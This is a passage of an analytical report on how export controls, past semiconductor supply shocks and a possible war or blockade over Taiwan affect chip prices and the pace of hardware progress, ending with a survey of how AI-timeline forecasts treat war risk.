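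China could also speed progress by forcing the leading firms to compete harder, but there is little sign of this yet:

- Nvidia no longer counts on China, and elsewhere AMD and Google put more pressure on it than Huawei does.
- If Low and colleagues are roughly right, ASML won't face a competitor in EUV for another decade.
- The memory makers face real Chinese competition in ordinary DRAM, but AI demand gives them a much stronger reason to improve HBM.

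SMIC raised its prices in 2026, which a company trying to win customers from TSMC would be unlikely to do. Only 7.8% of its third-quarter revenue, about $250 million, came from the United States.

Separation may even have slowed some work at the frontier. Cao and colleagues found that American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors patented less after the United States began restricting Chinese firms in their main field. They found no decline among American firms in general, so the harm was probably limited to firms with those ties.

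### Did the controls create a rival?

Some critics argue that export controls have built up the competitors they were meant to hold back. CEPA points to earlier American controls on satellites and encryption, which led foreign manufacturers to advertise products as free of American restrictions. Arm's chief executive, René Haas, similarly warned that chip controls force "other ecosystems to grow up".

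The opposing view is that China was building a chip industry anyway. Its national chip fund dates from 2014 and its "Made in China 2025" plan from 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, the year before the United States put it on the Entity List. On this view, the controls mainly denied Chinese firms good foreign products while they tried to catch up.

Both accounts are partly right. China already had the ambition and the money, but its chip companies lacked demanding customers at home. Huawei had TSMC make its best chips, and SMIC could buy proven foreign tools instead of untested Chinese ones. Export controls removed those options, so Chinese suppliers gained customers who had to put up with early faults and help fix them.

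Share prices support this account. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025) found that when the United States put a Chinese firm on the Entity List, shares in the firm's Chinese suppliers gained 3.48% relative to the return expected from the wider market's movements, while shares in its American suppliers lost 2.93%. Investors already knew about China's industrial plans, so the gain suggests they expected the listing itself to bring Chinese suppliers more business. State-owned firms led the increase in innovation after these listings, whereas private firms led the increase after the 2007 rule. The government's programme may therefore have shaped the recent response more than the earlier one.

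China's effort might continue even if the controls were relaxed. The surge in rare-earth patents after 2010 faded once China lifted its restrictions, because firms could buy the metals cheaply again. The pressure on Chinese chip firms may not ease in the same way, because their own government can preserve a protected market for domestic chips by holding up imports such as the H200, even when Washington allows the sales.

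## What past supply shocks did to chip prices and chip improvement

Export controls and subsidies change the chip industry over years, but trade disputes, accidents and surges in demand have sometimes disrupted it within weeks. Those disruptions are another place to look for an effect on progress. In most of them, prices jumped and shortages lasted from a few weeks to about three years. New generations of chips kept arriving at about the usual pace.

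A supply shock can raise the price of existing chips, reduce the number that factories ship, or delay the next generation. Higher prices and lost output are level effects, which fade as supply recovers. A delay is more serious, but it would become a rate effect, slowing the pace of improvement, only if the gaps between later generations also grew.

### Price floors on Japanese memory chips

American firms made about 70% of the world's DRAM in 1978 but only 20% in 1986, when Japanese firms made 75%. During the slump of 1985, American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of "dumping" (selling below a fair price), and most of the American firms stopped making DRAM. The two governments signed the Semiconductor Trade Arrangement in September 1986. The United States suspended its dumping cases, and Japanese exporters promised not to sell below price floors that the Commerce Department would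 set for DRAM and one other type of memory.

According to Flamm's (1993) reconstruction, the department gave each company its own floor every quarter, based on a projection of what the company's chips had cost to make in the previous quarter. Costs usually fall fast in this industry, so a floor based on old costs is too high. If costs fell by 10% a quarter, a floor one quarter out of date would be 11% above current cost. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, likewise criticised the floors for ignoring the learning curve. The first floors relied on such old data that the American price of a 256-kilobit chip almost doubled by late September 1986.

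Chips remained cheaper in other countries, and brokers reportedly smuggled them into the United States by car. The US government wanted Japan to stop the cheap sales in those countries too, and in April 1987 it put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Japan's trade ministry pressed the country's chipmakers to limit investment in new capacity and to produce less, asking for a 10% cut early that year.

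Demand from computer makers then recovered, and chips ran short. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, roughly quadrupled in early 1988. Most large buyers had contracts and paid less, but the price of a 256K chip still rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. The price of a gigabyte of DRAM has fallen about 36% a year over the long run, according to AI Impacts (2020). At that rate the chip would have cost $0.90 by the end of 1988, so buyers were about three years behind the trend. This comparison overstates the harm, because many buyers were moving to newer chips that held four times as much.

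The price floors can't explain the worst of the shortage, because Flamm found that American contract prices were well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. A defender of the agreement argued in Tech Monitor in 1988 that shortages had happened before and that ending the agreement would not add a single chip to the supply. The second claim was probably true in the short run, since nobody can build a fab in a few months. But Japanese firms had already cut output and held back investment under government pressure, so they had less capacity when demand returned. Large customers in Japan also paid less than foreign ones during the shortage, which suggests that export restrictions were keeping chips in Japan.

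EPROM, the other type of memory under the agreement, also had price floors, but its price did not spike as DRAM's did, and several American firms still made it. Price floors seem to have done less damage than the combination of production cuts and few suppliers outside Japan. David Yoffie, a Harvard professor who later joined Intel's board, blamed the DRAM shortage on the loss of American suppliers rather than on the agreement, and the EPROM comparison fits that explanation too.

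The higher prices helped newer competitors in South Korea expand faster. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai had begun making memory chips before the agreement, which did not cover them. By the early 1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world. The American firms that had left did not come back, and a joint venture to restart American production collapsed in 1990 because it lacked money and purchase commitments.

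Memory technology kept improving through the shortage. Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, dates the end of a twenty-year fall in memory prices to 1987, but reports that a new generation of DRAM had arrived about every three years since the mid-1970s. Manufacturers kept shrinking the 256K chip during the shortage, and the time a standard one took to deliver data fell from 150 to 120 billionths of a second. Dates in Flamm's later study, *Measuring Moore's Law*, imply that memory makers first used a 1,000 nm process in 1987 and an 800 nm process in 1988, when the shortage was at its worst.

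Intel's experience shows that a company can fall behind while the frontier advances. Making DRAM had driven Intel's work on new manufacturing processes. After it stopped making DRAM in 1985, it fell two to three years behind the memory makers and did not catch up until 1997.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chip and display materials to South Korea. They were hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings required for lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, used mainly in displays. Japanese firms dominated the world market for all three. Exporters now needed a licence for each shipment, and approval could take up to 90 days.

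Spot prices for memory rose by about a fifth that month, then fell back because manufacturers had large unsold stocks. No major Korean chip plant is known to have stopped. Japan began approving some shipments in August, so this case is evidence about the effects of a delay and a threatened embargo, not a complete one.

South Korea replaced some of the imports quickly. Korean firms such as Soulbrain produced more hydrogen fluoride, and imports of the chemical from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Photoresists for EUV lithography were harder to replace. Samsung could get some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and the American firm DuPont agreed to develop them in South Korea, but Japan remained the main supplier. Japan lifted the special restrictions in 2023.

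Samsung, which depended on these materials for its most advanced chips, started volume production at 5 nm in 2020 and at 3 nm in 2022. The Korean replacements made supply more secure, but they mostly reproduced materials that Japanese firms already sold. In that respect they were more like China's replacements for foreign chipmaking tools than like the new motors that followed the 2010 rare-earth shortage.

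### Nexperia and the price of a missing part

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, sells billions of simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many for a few cents each. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took powers over the company, saying it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. A few days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Most of the silicon came from Europe, so the dispute separated silicon production in Europe from packaging in China.

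Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. But Nexperia's European managers had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, and the conflict inside the company continued into 2026.

The Nexperia dispute had no visible effect on chip technology. None was likely, because Nexperia's parts use old processes and other companies make similar parts. Carmakers couldn't switch at once because they first have to test each replacement for safety and reliability. A country can therefore stop production of expensive goods by withholding very cheap chips, without slowing the development of better chips.

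### The loss of Qatar's helium

Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and no other gas does this as well at a reasonable price. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that Qatar produced about 30% of the world's supply until war closed the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026), and Russia restricted its helium exports in April. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China followed in July.

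Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that the country bought nearly 88% of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Its dependence on a single supplier grew while governments were talking about resilience.

The known losses at fabs are small. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. SK Hynix said early in the crisis that it was very unlikely to be affected because it had enough stock and suppliers. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

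Chip companies have reasons to play down such problems, so their output is better evidence than their statements. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC makes those chips in Taiwan, so the increase would have been difficult if helium had seriously limited production there. A fab could still have lost a few per cent of its output without outsiders noticing.

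Buyers turned to the United States, which by July had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers can also outbid many other users, such as sellers of party balloons. But the switch has made chipmakers dependent on one country again, a risk that Wang (2026) describes in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. The United States would have less helium in reserve in another emergency, because it finished selling its national stockpile in 2024.

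### Fires at chip and chemical plants

Accidents are easier to interpret than political disputes because their timing doesn't depend on market conditions. On 4 July 1993 an explosion destroyed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made more than half of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in chip packages. The company had a one-month stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993).

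Memory prices rose before anyone ran out. Tech Monitor reported that distributors wanted $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33 about a week earlier. It attributed the increase to panic rather than real scarcity, because other resin makers had spare capacity and large computer makers had stocks. Buyers also rushed to place orders. In July, manufacturers received $112 of new orders for every $100 of chips they shipped. By October, the figure had fallen to $100.

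Tech Monitor reported that in August Sumitomo was still struggling to find replacement resin and did not know when it could restart. It resumed production before the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* credited the restart with preventing the shortage that buyers had feared. Chip sales for 1993 were on course to rise 29%, so the fire did little to reduce the industry's total output. StorageNewsletter argues that the fire worsened a memory shortage already developing, which would explain why the market stayed tight after the plant reopened.

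A fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, in September 2013 threatened the supply of chips more directly. Evertiq (2013) reported that the plant accounted for more than 10% of the world's DRAM wafers. Wang (2013) reported in *DRAM stocks soar on Hynix fire* that the spot price of a standard chip rose 17.84% by the middle of the next day. However, an analyst expected weak PC demand to hold down contract prices. Outsiders thought a full recovery could take up to six months.

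Stockpiles and alternative suppliers can prevent even a brief shortage. In August 2025, a fire damaged one of two production lines at a Japanese plant that makes a cleaning gas for chip factories. The memory chip maker Kioxia expected no immediate effect on production because it had gas in stock and could buy more elsewhere, Claims Journal (2025) reported.

None of these fires slowed the arrival of new chip generations, which sped up after 1993. Flamm found that new manufacturing nodes came every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that. He links the change to Sematech and later international planning, which helped suppliers get all the tools and materials for a new node ready at the same time.

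### Hard drives after the Thai floods

Hard drives store data on spinning magnetic discs rather than on chips, so they are only an analogy, but a useful one because a disaster struck a concentrated industry with a long record of technical progress. In October 2011, when Thailand made about 40% of the world's drives, floods there closed factories belonging to Western Digital, one of the two largest drive makers, and to suppliers that other drive makers also relied on.

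Worldwide hard drive shipments fell by almost a third in the last quarter of 2011. The average price of a drive rose by more than a quarter, and some retail prices doubled. Western Digital restarted its first flooded factory within two months, and industry production largely recovered during 2012, but the price per gigabyte stayed above its pre-flood level for about two years.

Growth in the amount of data that engineers could fit on each square inch of disc also slowed, from roughly 40% a year during the 2000s to only 10–15% a year in much of the following decade. The timing alone is not enough to conclude that the floods damaged research.

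A technical limit explains the slowdown much better. To store more data, engineers shrink the magnetic grains on the disc, but very small grains lose their direction at room temperature. The solution was to use a more stable material and heat it briefly with a laser while writing. Drive makers had been working on this long before the floods, but it reached volume production only in 2024. Seagate, whose own drive factories stayed dry, ran into the same limit. If lost production had caused the slowdown, Seagate should have pulled far ahead of Western Digital, but it did not.

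Prices may have been slow to fall after the floods partly because the industry had fewer competitors. Before the floods, Western Digital had agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business and Seagate had agreed to buy Samsung's. Once those deals closed, only three large drive makers remained.

### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

The pandemic caused a shortage mainly by changing what people bought. Carmakers expected a slump in 2020 and cancelled chip orders, while people working at home bought more computers. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had already promised the capacity to other customers. Accidents such as a fire at a Renesas plant in March 2021 made matters worse. In *Fire at Renesas’s 12-Inch Wafer Fab Will Aggravate Tight Supply* (2021), TrendForce expected the fire to deepen the shortage of car chips.

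Carmakers left almost finished cars in factory yards because they lacked chips worth a few dollars. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would lose $210 billion of revenue in 2021, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Graphics cards were also scarce, partly because people used them to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia's RTX 3080 had a list price of $699 but often sold for twice that in 2021.

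New products nevertheless appeared on time:

| Product | Earlier release | Release near the start of the shortage | Next release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's leading node | 7 nm, 2018 | 5 nm, 2020 | 3 nm, end of 2022 |
| Nvidia's main data-centre chip | V100, 2017 | A100, May 2020 | H100, autumn 2022 |
| Nvidia's graphics cards | RTX 20 series, September 2018 | RTX 30 series, September 2020 | RTX 40 series, October 2022 |

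The gap between graphics card generations barely changed, while the gap between data-centre chip generations shrank from about three years to less than two and a half. TSMC took longer to move from 5 nm to 3 nm than from 7 nm to 5 nm, but in April 2020, before the worst of the shortage, it had already planned 3 nm production for the second half of 2022, and it narrowly met that target.

These products were well into development when the shortage began, so any damage to research might have appeared only later. TSMC's next step, to 2 nm, took slightly longer, at three years, but the industry's two-year cycle had ended long before the pandemic. Flamm dates its end to 2014, when Intel introduced its 14 nm process.

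### The memory and AI-chip shortage of 2026

The current shortage comes from AI. CNAS reports that AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, and that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Prices of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, rose by more than 300%. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage because each gigabyte of it takes as much wafer area as three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

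AI companies have outbid makers of phones and PCs for memory chips. Industry analysts cited by CNAS expect memory shortages and higher prices to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. The chips in the best phones are still improving, but many people may have to keep an old phone or buy a worse one.

The cost of AI computing has risen too, at least for companies that rent it. By early 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 cost more than it had several years before. Newer chips normally push down the rent of older ones, and with performance per dollar growing 49% a year, the rent of an H100 should have fallen by about a third each year. The rent of the newer B200 also rose, from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5 in mid-March.

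Expensive memory can also raise the purchase price of AI hardware. If ordinary memory normally makes up 5% of a server's cost and its price rises sevenfold, the server costs 30% more, which would put buyers eight months behind. Large buyers often have long-term contracts, so many will have paid less than this.

Higher prices have not visibly delayed the next generations of chips. TSMC still plans to introduce its A14 process in 2028. Scarcity probably contributed to Nvidia's decision to move capacity from the H200 to its newer, better Rubin chips, because it gave the company more reason to use each wafer for the chip that would earn the most.

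However, scarcity can keep old chips in use longer. Meta has said it will extend the life of some older data centres because it can't get new servers quickly enough. The average chip in use may therefore improve more slowly than the best chip on sale. CNAS wants the United States to send fewer chips to China, and the shortage strengthens its argument, but market data clearly show the rise in prices.

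### Do shortages pay for later progress?

A shortage raises chip prices, and chipmakers can spend the extra money on factories and research. Japanese firms earned about $1.2 billion in profit from one-megabit DRAM in 1988. A shortage could therefore speed progress later, even if it hurts buyers at the time.

Much of the money pays for capacity, and chipmakers often build too much of it. During the shortage of 2021, customers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers to make sure they got enough chips. Manufacturers mistook this for real demand and expanded, then had idle factories and heavy losses when the extra orders disappeared. As CNAS shows, TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI took off. A new fab takes two to four years to build, so those cuts helped cause the shortage of 2026.

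There is less evidence that shortages produce better chips. Memory makers have had several very profitable periods in the past decade, yet CNAS reports that improvements in memory density have stalled. Engineers are struggling to shrink the structures that hold each bit, and extra money has not solved the problem quickly. Repeated booms and busts have also reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones, leaving fewer companies to try different solutions.

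New competitors are probably the most lasting benefit of a supply shock. High prices in 1988 helped South Korean firms grow, and two of them now make most of the world's HBM. The present shortage may also help Samsung's foundry business grow, since TSMC has sold its 2 nm capacity through 2028 and some customers are looking elsewhere. But a new supplier needs years of orders to become a serious rival, and those orders could disappear if the boom ends.

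### What the cases have in common

| Shock | What buyers lost | Effect on prices | Time to recover | Pace of new technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Japan agreement, 1986 | Japan cut memory output in 1987 and limited investment | 256K chips up about 60% in two years; spot prices briefly quadrupled | About two to three years | New DRAM generations still came every three years |
| Sumitomo fire, 1993 | Over half the world's supply of one resin | Some memory modules doubled in about a week | Plant restarted within six months | No slowdown; nodes came faster from the mid-1990s |
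| Thai floods, 2011 (hard drives, not chips) | Almost a third of shipments for a quarter | Average up by more than a quarter | Output under a year; prices about two years | Slower, but mainly because of a technical limit |
| SK Hynix fire, 2013 | Output from a plant with over 10% of DRAM wafers | Spot price up 18% in a day | Up to six months expected | No visible change |
| Japan–Korea dispute, 2019 | Quick access to three materials | Memory spot prices up about a fifth, briefly | Weeks for prices; controls lasted until 2023 | Samsung's new nodes kept coming |
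| Pandemic shortage, 2020–22 | Chips for cars, graphics cards and other goods | Some graphics cards at twice list price | About two to three years | New nodes and GPUs arrived on time |
| Nexperia dispute, 2025 | Cheap chips packaged in China | No reliable overall figure | About a month for the first exports; longer for normal supply | Not affected |
| Loss of Qatari helium, 2026 | About 30% of world helium | Little known effect on chip prices | Not yet over | No visible change |
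| AI shortage, 2025–26 | Memory and advanced chips for many buyers | Some DRAM up more than sevenfold | SK Hynix says it could last until 2030 | No visible delay so far |

Chip technology kept advancing partly because engineers work on a node for years before it reaches a factory, and a few months without resin or helium need not interrupt that work. Most of the shocks also hit a material or a simple part, which buyers could take from their stocks or get from another supplier.

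Heat and cost slowed chip improvement more than supply shocks did. Flamm found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on one standard set of tests grew about 58% a year in the late 1990s but only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. From about 2004, running chips any faster made them too hot. Nvidia and AMD later waited five years, from 2011 to 2016, to move their graphics chips to a new node because the one in between saved too little money. Those delays were longer than any that followed a supply shock.

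Past supply shocks offer only limited reassurance about the effects of politics. A shortage usually raises the income of companies that can still sell chips, whereas an export control takes customers away from them, so past shocks don't show whether lost sales would reduce research. There are also few cases, and chip generations come two or three years apart, so a delay of several months could easily go unnoticed.

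Most of the interruptions were also short. If one had lasted many years, firms might have run out of inventory, lost skilled staff and postponed the next node. In every case, the company with the best technology kept operating. We can infer little from a fire at a resin plant about what would happen if TSMC lost its fabs in Taiwan, where it both makes the most advanced chips and develops their successors.

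## What a war or blockade over Taiwan would do

A war over Taiwan could hold back computing hardware more than all the export controls, tariffs and subsidies of recent years combined. China considers the self-governed island part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. TSMC, the Taiwanese company with the best chipmaking technology, kept running through past supply shocks, but a war might stop it.

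### What depends on Taiwan in late 2026

TSMC has nearly 90% of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity, and almost all of it is in Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025 came from processes of 7 nm and below, so most of that revenue comes from chips that buyers would find hard to replace. Production can also depend on very few sites. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC could at one time make Apple's most advanced chips in only one building.

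TSMC also does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so even its Arizona chips depend on the island. This packaging includes CoWoS, the method TSMC uses to join an accelerator's processor to its memory. Servers are easier to replace because Nvidia's Taiwanese contractors Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn) and Wistron have factories in other countries.

Taiwanese firms also supply fabs in other countries. Gudeng makes the sealed pods that keep dust off the patterned masks in EUV machines, and GlobalWafers is one of the largest makers of blank silicon wafers, though many of its factories are abroad. Samsung and Intel could therefore lose some production even if nobody attacked their fabs.

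### A blockade, a war or a takeover

A blockade could soon stop Taiwan's fabs working, even without damaging them. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates nearly half of its electricity. A power cut can ruin wafers that have already spent weeks in a fab. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said its factories depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world" for chemicals, spare parts and engineering software, according to PC Gamer's *An invasion of Taiwan would shut down global chip production*.

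If a blockade ended within weeks, production could probably recover within months, as it did after many past supply shocks. A long blockade would cause more lasting damage, because engineers would leave and customers would redesign their chips for other foundries. It would also hurt China. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) cites a CSIS study that found nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the strait, including 58% of China's seaborne imports in 2024.

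A war would probably destroy much of the industry, whoever won. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would blow up its fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands, because the threat would not deter China and carrying it out could damage morale at home. They find subtle sabotage more credible, such as damaging the masks that carry chip patterns without touching the building. They also think Taiwan is unlikely to evacuate its key engineers, partly because it would have to identify the irreplaceable people in the middle of a war.

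China would struggle to run even undamaged fabs. An expert quoted by Fortune (2023) said it would be extraordinarily difficult without imported materials and maintenance. ASML could withhold parts and engineers. But Yadav and Reason doubt that other countries would keep up sanctions for long, so China might eventually restart some production.

China could also try to gain control of TSMC without an invasion. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, China disrupts Taiwan's air and sea traffic until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Buyers with credit from China's sovereign wealth fund then bid for 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic if Taiwan accepts. The stake would cost about $153 billion, less than TSMC's expected sales in 2026. The United States would find this hard to stop because it would have to be the first to use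 force.

A takeover of this kind might not slow progress much at first. The fabs and most of the engineers would still be there, and Beijing would decide who got the chips. Later progress would depend on whether foreign suppliers stayed. If ASML and the American toolmakers left, TSMC could run its existing machines until parts wore out, but it would struggle to develop new nodes.

### Why estimates of recovery differ so much

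Estimates of how long the world would need to recover range from under two years to about fifteen, largely because they describe different losses.

The short estimate appears in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post cites a report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, but doesn't explain the reasoning behind it. Twenty months is a plausible estimate of the gap in technology. Samsung began 3 nm production in 2022, the same year as TSMC, and Intel has been making its 18A chips since 2025. But a rival that could match TSMC's best chip would still need years to match its output, so 20 months is a better estimate of when the world would again have chips as good as TSMC's than of when it would have as many.

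The long estimate, from a 2022 discussion described in the same post as "more apocalyptic", is that microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". This assumes that the world loses Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its engineers and the smaller firms that supply fabs elsewhere, and that replacing it costs trillions of dollars. The estimate is a judgement unsupported by any calculation. A specialist interviewed there thought the world would be at least a decade behind.

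The 15-year estimate looks too pessimistic. Taiwan has only about a fifth of the world's chipmaking capacity, although it has most of the advanced capacity. Fabs in South Korea, the United States, Japan, Europe and China can make far more than the whole world made in the early 2000s. Output could fall to that level only if a lack of Taiwanese parts closed most of those fabs for years, and their owners would have strong reasons to find substitutes.

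A third estimate, which falls in between, comes from a researcher at the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs. According to Tom's Hardware, the researcher warned that a single missile could stop production of new iPhones for about three years and cut world output by 6–10%. One missile would not destroy six fabs, so the researcher was presumably allowing for how easily shock and contamination ruin delicate machines. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, which reproduces a New York Times investigation, cites a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and China's by 16%.

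New fabs typically take three to five years to build, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs but spared those elsewhere, three to five years would be a better guess than 20 months for how long chip output would take to return to its prewar level. The performance of the best available chips could recover sooner, since Intel and Samsung already have 2 nm-class processes.

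### How far behind the stock of computing power would fall

A simple calculation shows how much computing power a war could cost. Suppose that sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5 times a year, and that a war cuts them to 15% of their pre-war rate for 20 months. Growth of 2.5 times a year is a continuous rate of *g* = ln(2.5) = 0.916. If sales have always grown at that rate and nobody has thrown chips away, the installed stock on the day war begins equals annual sales divided by *g*. If sales then run at a share *f* of their pre-war rate for *T* years, the stock multiplies by

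1 + *f* × *g* × *T*

With *f* at 0.15 and *T* at 1.67 years, the stock ends at about 1.2 times its starting size. Without the war, it would have passed that level within three months and reached 2.5^1.67, or 4.6, times its starting size by the end of the period. The war therefore leaves the world about 17 months behind trend.

The 15% is a guess, and so is the 20 months. The table varies both.

| Sales during the disruption, compared with the pre-war rate | Stock after 20 months (trend: 4.6 times) | Delay after 20 months | Delay after 3 years | Delay after 5 years |
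| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 times | 20 months | 36 months | 60 months |
| 5% | 1.1 times | 19 months | 34 months | 57 months |
| 15% | 1.2 times | 17 months | 31 months | 53 months |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 15 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 13 months | 25 months | 44 months |
| 100%, but no growth | 2.5 times | 8 months | 19 months | 37 months |

The length of the disruption matters much more than how many chips the surviving fabs make. Even if sales held steady at their pre-war rate, after 20 months the world would be eight months behind the pre-war trend, because that trend rises so steeply.

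15% may be too high for a war in 2027. Paul Triolo of CSIS told Fortune in 2023 that the Arizona plant would be a small single-digit percentage of TSMC's capacity. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* cites an estimate that TSMC's American investments might shift only 15% of production by 2030. Samsung and Intel would add some capacity, but a shortage of packaging could limit output at all three companies.

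The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Stockpiles.** Twenty months of sales at 15% equal only three months of normal sales. If chipmakers and their customers held another three months of finished AI chips outside Taiwan, those chips would add as much computing power as all the surviving fabs, and the delay would fall to 15 months.
- **Retired chips.** If owners scrapped a tenth of their stock each year, it would end at 1.1 times its starting size and the delay would be 19 months. In a shortage, though, most owners would keep old chips running.
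- **Better designs.** If new designs made the surviving output 52% more powerful each year, the recent pace for Nvidia's best chips, the delay would shrink by only about a month. Engineers would also be busy adapting existing designs to other foundries.
- **Power.** If a lack of electricity would have slowed growth anyway, the war would cost less than the example suggests. That doesn't seem to have been the main limit lately. Stratechery reports that TSMC's C.C. Wei described the shortage as one of chips, not power.

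The example also stops just as production recovers. If sales then returned to their pre-war rate and again grew 2.5-fold a year, the delay would settle at about 20 months. That would be a very large level effect, and it would become a rate effect if the world had also lost the people who develop new nodes, so that each later generation took longer.

### Could wartime spending replace the fabs?

A war would also bring huge military budgets, and governments that saw AI as a weapon would pay very high prices for chips. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger expect a war to create strong incentives to speed up work on AI weapons. Military orders helped launch the integrated circuit in the 1960s, so some people might expect military demand to advance chip technology again.

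After the loss of Taiwan, chipmakers would have customers but lack the means to produce enough chips, the reverse of their situation in the 1960s. An advanced fab can cost upwards of $20 billion, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. At that price, the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 would pay for about 36 fabs.

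Spending would raise AI chip production fastest by taking capacity from other products. Suppose 10% of the world's leading-edge capacity survived, and AI chips had used 60% of the total before the war, roughly their expected share of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. If governments gave all the surviving capacity to AI, production of AI chips would be 17% of its pre-war level, instead of 10% if AI kept its 60% share. Phones and PCs would get nothing from those fabs. The gain from reallocation shrinks as AI's normal share of production rises, because less capacity is used for other products.

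Nvidia could not quickly move production of its chips to Samsung or Intel either. Its engineers would have to adapt each design to the new foundry's rules, order new masks and wait while the foundry learned to make the chip with few faults. Nvidia would also have to wait behind Samsung's and Intel's existing customers, some of whom would have contracts. The move could easily take a year or more, although a government could shorten the wait by setting those contracts aside.

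New fabs would need machines that can't be made quickly, even with more money. Yadav and Reason put TSMC's share of all ASML's machines at 50%. If a replacement programme needed 150 EUV machines and ASML could supply 50 a year for it, the last would arrive after three years and would still need to be installed and tuned. TSMC can build quickly in Tainan because it has experienced builders, suppliers and engineers nearby, but most of them would be in the war zone.

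Wartime money could therefore ease the shortage in the second year but probably could not end it until the third to fifth year. After that, the world might have several strong foundries instead of one. They could speed up progress if they competed and tried different methods, but they would first have to relearn much of what TSMC already knew.

### How forecasters treat the risk

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten things that must all go right for AI to transform the economy by 2043. One is a 70% chance that no war, such as one between China and Taiwan, derails progress. The product of all ten is 0.4%. Without the war factor it would be about 0.6%, so war explains little of the paper's scepticism. Much of it comes from other steps, such as a 40% chance that AI systems can learn human jobs without years of step-by-step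 practice.

They count a delay as a failure if it pushes AI past the 2043 deadline. That makes sense if AI would otherwise arrive in about 2040, but if it would arrive in 2030, even a five-year delay would leave it well before the deadline. AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that 2030 now looks much more realistic than they thought, which makes their 30% chance of derailment by war harder to defend.

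*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that most AI forecasts either leave war out or assume that a conflict over Taiwan would be about AI. The post argues that China might attack for other reasons before its leaders pay much attention to advanced AI. That argument was more persuasive when many forecasters expected the most powerful systems in the 2030s. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose earlier forecasts the post discusses, moved its dates sharply earlier. Its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, there is less time for a war unrelated to AI to start before then.

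*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* models a war that destroys Taiwan's industry in either March or November 2026. Both dates passed without an invasion. Although they were scenarios rather than predictions, they show how quickly estimates tied to a particular year go out of date.

The available odds of an invasion are high but inconsistent:

| Source of the odds | Period | Chance of invasion | Average chance per year |
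| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, a prediction market, in late 2025 or early 2026 | By the end of 2027 | 22% | About 12% |
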